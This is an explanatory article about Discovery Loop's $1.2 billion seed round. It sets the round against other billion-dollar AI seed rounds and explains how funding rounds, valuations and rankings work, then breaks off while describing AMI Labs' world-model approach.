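# Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round compared with other record AI seed rounds

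## What Discovery Loop is and what it announced

On 2 December 2026, Discovery Loop, an artificial intelligence company in Palo Alto, California, announced that it had raised $1.2 billion in a seed round, which is a company's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. Four long-serving Google engineers and researchers founded the company in August to build AI systems that do research. These systems would design an experiment, run it and use the result to choose what to try next. The company is starting with research on AI itself.

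Discovery Loop's chief executive, Jeff Dean (2026), announced the round in a blog post, *Our Seed Round*. He wrote that two venture capital firms, Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures, had led it. (Venture capital firms use money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments to buy shares in young private companies.) The other investors included Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital, Google's parent company Alphabet, and more than 200 individuals, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Discovery Loop had 43 employees by then, so it raised about $28 million per employee.

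Dean gave no valuation for the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, noted the omission and wrote that Business Insider had reported talks in August at a valuation of around $10 billion.

The sum is enormous for a first round, though other AI researchers have raised comparable amounts. LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, raised a $1.03 billion seed round in March. Rounds like these are hard to interpret because investors are funding both an idea and the people behind it. Those who put $1.2 billion into Discovery Loop may believe that AI is about to automate research, or that Jeff Dean and three old colleagues will build something valuable whatever they decide to work on. Most of them probably believe some of each. The order of events in 2026 matters here because it limits what the investors could have known when they decided to invest.

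### The founders

Dean had announced the company on 5 August in an online thread. In the excerpts that he and Jordan Jacobs, Radical's managing partner, published in the firm's newsletter, Dean wrote that the four founders had worked together for 14 to 30 years.

Dean joined Google in 1999 and co-founded its Google Brain research team, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg (2026), and he later became Google's chief scientist. Sanjay Ghemawat, Dean's collaborator for more than two decades, co-created the Google File System, Bigtable and Spanner, which let Google store huge amounts of data across many machines. Quoc Le, another co-founder of Google Brain, helped invent sequence-to-sequence learning, a way of training a neural network to turn one string of symbols into another, such as an English sentence into a French one. Oriol Vinyals, a vice president of research at Google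 DeepMind, did pioneering work on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and later co-led Google's Gemini models with Dean.

Much of this comes from *Our Investment in Discovery Loop*, by Jacobs and Rosenberg, who are partners at a firm that was investing in the company. They call the founders "legends" and repeat the view that Dean is the greatest software engineer of all time. Readers can discount the praise, but the jobs and inventions are well documented, and Google's management spoke of at least two of the founders in similar terms. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai and Hassabis told Google's AI staff on launch day that Dean was leaving after 27 years. Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, credited Dean and Ghemawat with work ranging from Google's early search infrastructure to the neural networks behind modern AI. He also described Google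 as a founding investor in the new company.

### What the company wants to do

Dean says the plan is to "automate the experimental loop", which is the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, judging the result and choosing the next one. For example, a researcher might suspect that a small change to the training recipe would let a language model learn more from the same text. The researcher trains one small model with the change and one without, compares their scores, and then keeps the change, drops it or tries a variant. People mostly do this work by hand. Jacobs and Rosenberg describe the manual process as sequential and slow, and write that Discovery Loop's systems will run thousands of experiments in parallel, with the AI taking every step.

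Machine learning is a convenient place to begin because every step of the example above happens on a computer. Software can in principle complete the whole loop without waiting for anyone to mix a chemical or build a prototype. The company can also use whatever it makes. Dean wrote at launch that the founders would be "our own first customers" and that they expected to learn quickly from it.

The larger ambition is outside computing. Dean wrote that the approach could help with important subproblems in nearly all of the US National Academy of Engineering's fourteen Grand Challenges, which include making solar energy economical and engineering better medicines. This is a careful claim, since helping with a subproblem is much less than solving the whole problem. Jacobs and Rosenberg are less guarded, and write of a turn toward "grand challenges in engineering, medicine, materials design, and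 clean energy".

Discovery Loop is therefore a research-automation startup, a young company that mainly plans to have AI carry out most or all of the experimental loop. It is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised it on the launch and the financing. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose and whose directors must weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its investors still own shares and hope to sell them at a profit.

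By December, according to Dean, the staff had built internal systems including a version control system (which tracks changes to code), a distributed file system, a scheduler that assigns jobs to computers, and a framework in which AI agents write code together. By its own count, the company had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops on these systems. Dean wrote that Discovery Loop had begun sharing early results with a small group of companies, but he mentioned no product on sale and no revenue.

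### How a funding round works

A young company that needs more money than its founders have, and that no bank would lend to, usually sells new shares to investors in rounds, months or years apart. The first substantial round is called the seed round, and later ones are usually called Series A, Series B, and so on. These labels are customary, and companies have some freedom in choosing them.

Most rounds have a lead investor, which negotiates the price and terms, and the company then fills the rest of the round with investors who accept them. Discovery Loop's round has two leads, so the firms speak of "co-leading". A round is oversubscribed if investors offer more money than the company chooses to take. Dean used that word in December without saying how much was offered, so Discovery Loop could have turned away a few million dollars or several billion.

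At closing, the parties sign the agreements and the company sells the shares. This can happen months after the company picks its lead investor, because lawyers have to draft the contracts, investors examine the company, and smaller participants have to sign up and send their money. Some rounds close in stages, with the lead investing first and others later. Before closing, the lead and the company typically have a short outline of the deal that does not legally oblige either to complete it, although a firm that withdrew without good reason would hurt its reputation with other founders.

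That leaves the price, which takes a little arithmetic. Imagine a company whose founders own all 8 million of its shares. They and the lead investor agree that the business, as it stands, is worth $8 million. That is the pre-money valuation, and it makes each share worth $1. The investors put in $2 million and receive 2 million newly created shares. The company now has everything it had before plus $2 million in the bank, so its post-money valuation is $10 million. The investors hold 2 million of the 10 million shares:

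stake sold = money raised ÷ post-money valuation = $2 million ÷ $10 million = 20%

The founders have gone from owning 100% of the company to owning 80%, without selling any shares of their own.

Dividing by the pre-money figure would wrongly give 25%. Reporters often write that a company raised money "at a valuation of" some amount without specifying whether it is pre-money or post-money. If the $10 million in the example were the pre-money figure, the post-money valuation would be $12 million and the investors would have bought just under 17%. Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion, but its post-money valuation has not been publicly confirmed, so the size of the round alone doesn't show how much of the company the founders gave up.

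### From launch to closing

Dean told Wired that the idea for the company had formed only in the last few weeks before the launch. In a June commencement address at the University of Washington, Dean did not hint at any plans, according to GeekWire's *The startup idea that convinced a UW computer science legend to leave*, though the speech did urge graduates to build tools that speed up science and engineering. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reports that on 25 July Dean was on stage at an event for would-be founders, where the interviewer asked which areas startups should tackle.

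Eleven days later, on 5 August, Google announced the departures and Discovery Loop launched. It had investors, but no office and no staff beyond the founders. The founders had shown slides to a handful of venture capital firms. Jacobs wrote in launch week that Radical had seen the presentation "just a few weeks back", so probably in July. In his launch thread, Dean named Radical and Khosla as the firms the founders had selected to lead the seed round, and Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet as participants. He wrote that the round would close "over the next few weeks". Wilson Sonsini's notice of the same day also describes the financing as still in progress.

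The company announced the closing on 2 December, 119 days after the launch. Seventeen weeks is longer than "a few" usually means. A round with more than 200 individual investors involves a lot of paperwork, so the delay does not necessarily mean that anything went wrong. Dean's post does not give a closing date, so the company may also have signed the agreements in September or October and waited to announce the closing until it had more to report.

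Discovery Loop announced in December that the round had closed, but the main investors had largely made their decision in the summer. Dean's December post names the same six firms that appeared in August, with the same two in the lead. On the financing, the post adds the total, the word "closed" and the long list of individuals.

This timing matters if the round is used to gauge investors' mood. Radical and Khosla agreed to lead on the basis of the slides, some conversations and four people's careers. The 43 staff, the software and the 5,000 loops came later, so they can't explain why the two firms agreed. They may have helped keep the firms in, since an investor can usually back out before closing, and all six stayed. They may also have swayed the individual investors, if those investors joined in the autumn.

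No one has published when each investor committed or how the $1.2 billion divides among the firms and the 200-odd individuals. It is also unclear whether the round grew. The Business Insider report that Stanciuc cites put the August talks at about $1 billion. The founders may have accepted more money as demand increased, or the August figure may have been a rough one.

A regulatory filing called Form D might show roughly when Discovery Loop received its first money, and whether that was nearer to August or to December. Companies that sell shares privately under US rules called Regulation D must file the form with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales. The SEC's *What is Form D?* gives the deadline as 15 days after the first sale, and the form then becomes public. Neither Dean's post nor the news reports of 2 December cite a Form D, and Discovery Loop would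 not have to file one if it sold its shares under a different exemption.

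## What counts as a seed round, and where this one ranks

Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion is the second-largest known seed round, behind the $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab raised in July 2025. That ranking covers only rounds that somebody has called a seed, a term US securities law does not define. Under other reasonable ways of counting a young company's funding, Discovery Loop ranks anywhere from second to about fifth.

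### A label, not a size

Most seed rounds are far smaller. Crunchbase, which keeps a database of startup funding, found that 75% of US seed deals in 2025 were for $5 million or less, according to *Seed Funding Hasn’t Stalled, But It’s Skewing Larger*, an article from Crunchbase's news site reposted by CryptoRank. Discovery Loop raised 240 times that $5 million. Traditionally, a seed round pays a few people to build a first version of a product and find out whether anybody wants it, and a Series A pays for growth once somebody does. The word "seed" still means that a round came early, but it indicates very little about the amount.

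Two $300 million rounds show how the seed label affects the rankings. Periodic Labs, a San Francisco company that applies AI to scientific experiments, raised that sum in 2025, and Crunchbase counts it as a seed round in CryptoRank's *The Largest Recent Seed Rounds Are All For AI Companies*. Ricursive Intelligence, another AI lab, announced the same amount as a Series A in January 2026, according to CryptoRank's *A Growing Share Of Seed And Series A Funding* (2026). Ricursive had already raised a seed round of about $35 million in late 2025. If its founders had waited two months and raised all the money at once, they could have called the roughly $335 million total a seed round, which would have outranked Periodic's.

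The same thing happens at $2 billion. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*, a report from another funding database, lists three companies tied for the largest round of 2025 among the deals it tracks. Thinking Machines Lab raised its $2 billion as a seed round, and Reflection AI raised the same amount as a Series B. The third company, Safe Superintelligence, had already raised $1 billion the year before.

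A company that raises a modest seed round and then a huge Series A drops out of the seed rankings, even if the two rounds are only months apart. This happened to Flapping Airplanes, a lab that wants to train AI with less data and computing power. Its founders started it in late 2025, according to Stanciuc's *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (2026), and it announced a $1 billion Series A on 21 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion; Bloomberg Reports $6 Billion Valuation* (2026) puts its January seed round at $180 million.

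xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has no seed round at all in Crunchbase's data. It launched in July 2023, and a Form D from that December showed that it had sold about $135 million of shares. The next May it announced a $6 billion round and called it a Series B. Some earlier sale must have been its first, and under the usual definition that sale was a seed, but nobody gave it the name.

Safe Superintelligence's round is harder to classify. The company, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, announced in September 2024 that it had raised $1 billion but didn't name a stage. Garfinkle (2025), in *The oxymoron of Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion seed round*, calls it a seed. That seems fair for the first known outside money of a company less than three months old, though the round wouldn't count under a strict definition based on the company's own label. Discovery Loop ranks the same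 either way because its round was larger.

### The ranking

Five rounds of $1 billion or more can reasonably be called seed rounds. One was raised by Ineffable Intelligence, a British lab founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver. The seed label for that round comes from funding-news trackers such as AgentScout's *Weekly Funding Roundup* (2026), which calls the round Europe's largest seed ever.

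| Rank | Company | Announced | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | Seed, in Crunchbase's data |
| 2 | Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Seed, in the company's own announcement |
| 3 | Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | Seed, according to AgentScout |
| 4 | AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | Seed, in Crunchbase's data |
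| 5 | Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | Seed, according to Garfinkle; the company named no stage |

Discovery Loop's round is therefore not the record, and Dean didn't say it was. It is 60% of the size of the largest round and only 9% bigger than Ineffable's. The four rounds below the largest are close enough in size that one more large investor could have changed their order.

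The next two rounds in CryptoRank's repost, from about March 2026, were each less than half the size of Safe Superintelligence's. Humans& raised $480 million in January 2026 for AI models centered on people's relationships with each other, and Unconventional AI raised $475 million in December 2025 to design energy-efficient chips.

The best available check for a larger seed that went unnoticed later in 2026 is FundingWatcher's *Seed stage startups list* (2026), a little-known database with figures up to 30 November, two days before Discovery Loop's announcement. The largest seed it listed for the previous 12 months was Ineffable's. The list includes only companies whose latest round was a seed, so it would miss a startup that raised a larger seed and then a Series A. It seems unlikely that a company could do both in a year without attracting a lot of press, but this one database is weak evidence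 for a ranking.

Emulate, a British startup whose founders worked on DeepMind's world models (AI systems that simulate how an environment behaves), is the closest to joining the ranking. On 17 September it was in advanced talks to raise up to $700 million in a seed round, according to Financial Times and Bloomberg reports summarized in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026). The parties hadn't agreed the terms, and there seems to have been no news of the round closing by early December. Even the full $700 million would put Emulate sixth, between Safe Superintelligence and Humans&.

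### Other ways to count

Restricting the list to US companies removes Ineffable, which is in London, and AMI Labs, which is in Paris. Both rank below Discovery Loop, so it stays second. US companies have raised three billion-dollar seed rounds, or two if Safe Superintelligence's doesn't count.

The ranking changes more if it counts any first round of outside money, whether or not it was called a seed round. It then has to include Project Prometheus, an AI company co-founded by Jeff Bezos, which became publicly known in November 2025 with a reported $6.2 billion. Some of that came from Bezos, and a founder's own money isn't outside money, but the split is unknown. If the ranking also includes companies outside AI, it has to add Altos Labs, a biotechnology company that studies how to rejuvenate cells and launched in January 2022 with $3 billion. On this count Discovery Loop is probably fourth.

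Another way to compare the companies is to add up what each raised in its first year, regardless of round. One advantage is that founders can't change their position by splitting the money differently or renaming a round.

Mirendil is the clearest example of why this matters. The San Francisco AI lab launched in June 2026 with a $200 million seed round. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it added the billion in November. Its $1.2 billion total matches Discovery Loop's, though it took slightly longer to raise, and the two companies share Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Google as backers. Yet Mirendil is nowhere near the top of a list of seed rounds, because only $200 million of its total was seed funding. Flapping Airplanes has raised $1.18 billion in roughly its first year, so by total raised it would rank just behind these two and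 ahead of Ineffable.

Counting all the money raised within a year of launch moves Safe Superintelligence from fifth to well above Discovery Loop, and also ahead of Thinking Machines Lab. Safe Superintelligence launched in June 2024, raised its first $1 billion that September and another $2 billion the following spring, for a total of $3 billion.

xAI shows that this method needs a definition as well. Its $6 billion arrived about 10 months after the public launch but 14 months after Musk incorporated the company. Anyone who starts the clock at the launch has to put xAI near the top, and anyone who starts it at incorporation has to leave that round out.

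Discovery Loop and Mirendil tie for fifth if the ranking includes both xAI and Project Prometheus, and for third if it includes neither. Discovery Loop's first year runs until August 2027, so its total could still rise.

Newspapers rank seed rounds by label, which works for identifying the companies that got a very large check at the very beginning. It is a poor guide to how much investors were willing to give young AI labs in general. Three companies raised a billion dollars or more in 2026 in rounds labeled as seeds. Including Mirendil and Flapping Airplanes brings the total to at least five.

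### How fast the money came

The reports of 2 December give different ages for Discovery Loop. Dean wrote of the "three months since we launched", while The Korea Daily's *Discovery Loop* (2026) says the company raised the money four months after launch. Four months is closer, since the gap was 119 days.

Safe Superintelligence went from public launch to announcing its funding faster than Discovery Loop did. It took 11 weeks, from June to September 2024, compared with 17 weeks for Discovery Loop and 21 for Thinking Machines Lab, from February to July 2025.

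AMI Labs is hard to rank by speed because it had no single launch day, so accounts of its age differ. LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to start a company, and he confirmed its name in December. The round came in March 2026, 16 weeks after the first date and about 12 weeks after the second, so AMI Labs was a little faster than Discovery Loop by either measure.

But a launch is partly a matter of publicity, and founders choose when to have one. Mirendil announced its existence and its seed funding together, so its time from launch to funding was zero. Discovery Loop launched before its round had closed. If its founders had waited until the round closed, its time would have been zero too.

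The date the lead founder's departure from their previous employer became public is harder to manipulate. Measured from that date, Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs each took about 16 weeks to announce their rounds, and Discovery Loop took 17. Ineffable took about three months, from news of Silver's exit from DeepMind in late January 2026 to news of the round in late April. Thinking Machines Lab took the longest, announcing its round almost ten months after its founder, Mira Murati, left OpenAI in September 2024.

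Discovery Loop was not unusually fast for this group. About four months seems normal when a very well-known researcher leaves a large lab and seeks a billion dollars. Some of that time is administrative, and companies may receive the money before they announce it. Humans&, for instance, announced its $480 million round in January 2026, four months after its founders started the company, but PitchBook includes the round in its report on the last quarter of 2025.

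### How the record grew

In 2015 the largest seed deal was $50 million, according to PitchBook data that Garfinkle cites. It went to the startup behind Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women. In March 2022 Yuga Labs, which made the Bored Ape Yacht Club digital collectibles, raised a $450 million seed round near the peak of a crypto boom. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in 2024, and Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025. The largest seed round in 2025 was 40 times the size of the largest in 2015.

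As of April 2025, three months before Thinking Machines Lab announced its round, the largest seed round PitchBook had recorded that year was $200 million, raised by Lila Sciences, a company that uses AI to run scientific experiments. A single deal can raise the record by a large amount.

Quibi, a short-video service that shut down in 2020, months after its launch, also complicates the ranking. Garfinkle found it on PitchBook's list of very large seeds and noted that it had raised more than $1 billion before it launched. About $1 billion of that came in 2018. If PitchBook files that round as a seed, then the first billion-dollar seed came four years before Yuga Labs' round and didn't go to an AI company. The record would then have only doubled between 2018 and 2025.

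Thinking Machines Lab has held the record since July 2025, but such large rounds have become more common, and three of the five in the table came in 2026. Seed rounds of more than $100 million have also become more common. Crunchbase counted 27 worldwide between the start of 2025 and about March 2026, and CryptoRank's repost says they were once "exceedingly rare".

Full-year US figures are a better guide than the record to how the whole market has changed. In 2018, 93% of seed deals were for $5 million or less, compared with 75% in 2025. The share of deals worth $10 million or more rose from 2% to 9%, or about 360 deals in 2025. The shift is larger in dollars. Rounds between $200,000 and $5 million took 70% of US seed money in 2018 and only 26% in 2025, according to CryptoRank. Thinking Machines Lab alone accounted for about a tenth of the $19.4 billion that US startups raised in seed rounds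 in 2025.

Crunchbase has a figure that combines seed and Series A rounds, which avoids most of the problems with how rounds are labeled. In the first weeks of 2026, rounds of $100 million or more received over 40% of all the money invested at these two stages worldwide. For US companies, the share was over half, according to CryptoRank's repost.

*$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare* (Garfinkle, 2026) correctly describes the 40% as a share of investment, but its headline calls it a share of rounds. The two shares can be very different. If one company raises $100 million and 50 others raise $2 million each, the large round accounts for half of the money but only about 2% of the deals. Crunchbase says that in a typical month there are still dozens of smaller seed rounds for every giant one.

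The figure is also less reliable than an annual one. It covers less than a month, in which Humans& alone raised $480 million. Small rounds tend to reach Crunchbase's database late, so the first tally for any period overstates large rounds' share, and the share for those weeks has probably fallen since. The shift toward large rounds is not in much doubt, because over the whole of 2025 rounds of $10 million or more took 51% of US seed money, up from about a third in 2024.

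Crunchbase attributes the growth to large venture firms that used to wait for later rounds but now invest at the beginning, at higher prices, because of "founder pedigree or company traction".

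## The other billion-dollar seed rounds and what followed them

None of the other four companies with billion-dollar seeds had a product when they raised the money, so "company traction" can't explain their rounds. Investors had little to judge except the founders' records and a research plan. Two of the companies are now old enough to compare with those investors' hopes. Thinking Machines Lab has customers and revenue but has lost most of its founders. Safe Superintelligence has released nothing, yet its valuation has risen at least fivefold.

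### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever was one of three researchers behind AlexNet, an image-recognition program that won a 2012 competition and convinced much of the field to pursue large neural networks. In 2014 he wrote the paper on sequence-to-sequence learning with Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who later co-founded Discovery Loop. He co-founded OpenAI the next year and was its chief scientist until he left in May 2024.

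A month later he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. The company's only goal is to build a safe AI that is far more capable than people. It said it would sell nothing until then, so that commercial deadlines would not distract the researchers.

SSI has never explained how it means to do this. The best clues come from Sutskever's interviews, particularly a long one with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, recounts how Sutskever divided the recent history of AI into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. In the second period, labs improved their models mainly by adding data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). He expected scaling to keep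 helping but thought further leaps would need new ideas.

Sutskever thought the main weakness of current models was that they generalize much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world at it. A second student practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career, because whatever helped them learn quickly also works on other problems. SSI is presumably looking for a training method that produces models like the second student, but nobody outside the company has seen one.

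SSI announced its first $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees and had published no research. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), another Chinese report, lists the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and SV Angel among the investors and gives the valuation as $5 billion. The company doesn't seem to have named a lead investor.

In the spring of 2025 SSI raised $2 billion more at a valuation of $32 billion. Nobody has said whether this valuation and the previous one are pre-money or post-money, but in every case the share price had risen to between five and six and a half times what it was about half a year earlier. SSI had released nothing in between. Outsiders can't tell whether the new investors had seen impressive work in private or paid a high price because many people wanted shares in Sutskever's company and few were for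 sale.

Gross left in June 2025 and went to Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive and Levy became president.

The biggest event since then is SSI's July 2026 deal with the chipmaker Nvidia. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia took a substantial stake and that SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months. The companies did not disclose the sum, but Bloomberg and the Financial Times put it at $5 billion, according to 智东西. 智东西 also reports that Nvidia agreed to the deal after closely examining SSI's secret research.

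Nvidia's look at SSI's work is the closest that work has come to an outside review. Nvidia employs people who could judge it, and $5 billion is a lot of money even for Nvidia. But SSI will use Nvidia's chips, so some of the investment will probably come back to Nvidia as revenue. That means Nvidia can reasonably take a chance on a lab that an ordinary investor would turn down.

The price Nvidia paid per share is not public either, so the latest known valuation is the $32 billion from 2025. The total SSI has raised is also uncertain. *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts it at about $8 billion including Nvidia's money, which matches the sum of the three known deals. PitchBook's figure, cited by 智东西, is $7 billion before Nvidia. If PitchBook is right, SSI has raised about $4 billion that it never announced. It seems more likely that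 the $7 billion already includes part of Nvidia's investment.

For a few weeks in August 2026, SSI seemed about to release its first model. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that the company planned to do so that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, then posted that he had just gained access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. Casado didn't name the model, but people quickly guessed that it was Sutskever's, and the Israeli business paper Globes ran the headline *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

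SSI released no model after the rumor, as FutureSearch later noted. FutureSearch gave the company a 3% chance of showing anything before the end of the year. By its count, SSI has roughly 50 employees and has released no model, product or paper in more than two years.

### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when it released ChatGPT. She launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about two dozen researchers, many of them former colleagues. They included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had developed the reinforcement learning algorithm used in training ChatGPT; Barret Zoph, who had led the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant; and Lilian Weng, who had led safety research.

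Thinking Machines Lab's plan was more conventional than Sutskever's. The company would build ordinary language models but design them for people to customize and work alongside. In *Inkling* (2026), it describes its mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment". Discovery Loop plans nearly the opposite, with the AI taking every step of an experiment and people mostly choosing the goals.

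Andreessen Horowitz led Thinking Machines' seed round. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported in June that the company had raised close to $2 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion, or about $12 billion post-money. The other investors included Accel, Nvidia, AMD, Cisco, the trading firm Jane Street and the government of Albania, where Murati was born. Albania invested $10 million. The company had no product when it confirmed the round in July, but Murati promised one within a couple of months.

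#### Tinker and Inkling

The product, Tinker, arrived in October 2025. It is a cloud service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further so that it does better at a particular job. For example, a bank might fine-tune a general model on its own research notes. Fine-tuning a large model normally takes a cluster of expensive chips and engineers to keep it running.

With Tinker, customers write the training procedure on their own computers, and Thinking Machines runs the heavy computation on its servers. *Thinking Machines*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, lists Tinker's four basic commands. The first works out how to change the model to reduce its errors on a batch of examples, and the second makes that change. The third generates text from the current model so the customer can check whether it is improving, and the fourth saves the result. Customers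 pay for each million tokens (words or parts of words) processed.

To keep this affordable, Tinker uses a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one layer of a model is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, which is about 16.8 million. Ordinary fine-tuning might adjust all of them. LoRA leaves the original grid, W, alone and trains two thin grids instead: B, which is 4,096 by 16, and A, which is 16 by 4,096. Multiplying B by A gives a full-sized grid of corrections to add to the original:

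adapted layer = W + B × A

The thin grids together hold 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as the original. Many customers can therefore share one copy of the large model, each with a small set of corrections. Because a small set of corrections can hold only a limited amount of information, LoRA is better for teaching a model a specialty than a vast body of new material.

At first, Tinker's customers could only fine-tune models that other companies had released, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Early users included research groups at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley. Schulman said the lab would release its own models in 2026, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, and it did so in July.

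The first was Inkling, which the company trained from scratch. Anyone can download its weights, or parameters. It has 975 billion of them, but its "mixture of experts" design sends each token through only some parts of the network. About 41 billion, or 4% of the total, are active at a time, so Inkling is much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

Inkling is not among the best models. Constantin (2026), in *Thinking Machines Inkling*, reports that Thinking Machines acknowledged this and had built the model for other firms to fine-tune. At its release, Inkling ranked thirteenth on an index of many benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and first among American models with downloadable weights, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting Thinking Machines Lab's Revenue and Valuation*.

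A successor, Inkling 2 Small, came out on 5 November and scored 31 on the index, 18 points above the earlier Inkling Small but 20 points below the model in tenth place. Some of the improvement comes from longer reasoning. Sacra cites measurements of about 150,000 output tokens per test task, up from 37,000, which raised the cost per task from $0.20 to $1.18.

Thinking Machines makes its money from Tinker. One customer, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, uses the service to improve AI performance on financial tasks (Fortune, 2026). The company hasn't published its revenue. In September, a source told TechCrunch that annualized revenue was above $100 million. The Information reported the same week that it was at least a few hundred million, according to PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*.

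Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12. Tinker's customers pay by use and can stop at any time, so the figure may change a lot from month to month. Even the lower estimate is substantial revenue for a service less than a year old. Tinker may not be profitable, though, because Thinking Machines has to pay for the chips it runs on.

#### The founders who left

Three of Thinking Machines Lab's six co-founders left within four months. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026, Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI with the researcher Sam Schoenholz (eWEEK, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Loses Key Leaders*, 2026). Some accounts also count Schoenholz as a founder, which brings the number of founders who left that month to three. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) describes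 a group of key employees leaving within a week.

The January departures followed an argument about who should run the technical work. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm, the three told Murati they were unhappy with the company's direction and proposed giving Zoph the final say over technical decisions. She replied that she was unhappy with how little Zoph had been getting done. By then the three had talked to OpenAI and Meta about moving there as a group.

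Weng also left for OpenAI in July 2026, the month Inkling came out. Four of the six have now left, and Murati and Schulman apparently remain. Стаценко's Russian report from November, *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*, puts the losses at a third of the whole team.

Investors who mainly backed the founders have therefore lost much of what they paid for. Yet the company shipped its first large model after most of these departures. The founders who left may have mattered less than their reputations suggested, or they may have already done a lot of the work. The model might also have been stronger if they had stayed, which would fit Inkling's middling scores.

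#### The later round that hasn't closed

Thinking Machines has spent more than a year trying to raise money at a much higher valuation. In November 2025 it wanted up to $5 billion at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. FutureSearch cites a report that the talks collapsed after the January departures. This is some evidence that investors were paying for particular people, because the product didn't change between December and February. But investors might have found $50 billion too much for a company with one young product even if no one had left.

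New talks became public in September 2026. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first gave the amount as at least $1 billion, at $40 billion or more pre-money, with Accel in talks to lead, and then revised the amount to between $5 billion and $6 billion. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, notes that many other outlets kept repeating the first number. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had been briefing its own investors. The firm knows the facts but also has a reason to present its holdings favorably.

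At the proposed $40 billion pre-money valuation, the seed investors' shares would be worth about 3.3 times what they cost, because those investors bought in at a $12 billion post-money valuation. The multiple would be somewhat lower if the company has issued more shares to its staff since the seed round. The fourfold increase PYMNTS reports compares the two pre-money valuations, $10 billion and $40 billion.

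In August, trades on Forge, a marketplace where employees and early investors sell shares in private companies, implied a value of around $13.5 billion for the company, barely above its seed valuation. Some discount is normal, because such trades are small and the shares often carry weaker rights than those a company sells to new investors. But two-thirds below the $40 billion under discussion is a very large discount, and the sellers may not have known about those discussions.

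Business Insider reported in early November that Thinking Machines was closing a $5 billion round at $40 billion pre-money. According to FutureSearch, there was no news by 25 November that the round had closed. Nvidia would supply about half the money, investing in a customer as it did with SSI. Thinking Machines has committed to using a gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation chips, with the first due in early 2027. FutureSearch estimates that this much computing power would cost roughly $50 billion, so the new round would pay for about a tenth of it.

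### AMI Labs

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on neural networks. His best-known contribution is the convolutional network, a design that made it practical for computers to recognize images. He founded Meta's AI research lab in 2013 and spent 12 years at the company. He is executive chairman of AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence). Its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who previously ran Nabla, a startup that makes AI tools for doctors.

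LeCun has argued for years that large language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. They learn by predicting the next token in a text, and he thinks that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about the physical world. AMI plans to build world models instead. Radical Ventures, in an article on new AI labs, explains the difference as predicting the next state of an environment rather than the next token. (Radical co-led Discovery Loop's round, so it has money on a different approach.)

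The obvious way to build a world model is to show a network a video and train it to draw the next frame. LeCun thinks this wastes effort, because most of a frame is unpredictable and unimportant. Nobody can say exactly how each leaf on a tree will move, and a robot crossing the street doesn't need to know. His alternative, which he calls a joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, has three parts:

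1. An encoder turns the part of the video that the system can see into a list of numbers summarizing it.
2. A second encoder does the same for a part that is hidden, such as the next few seconds.
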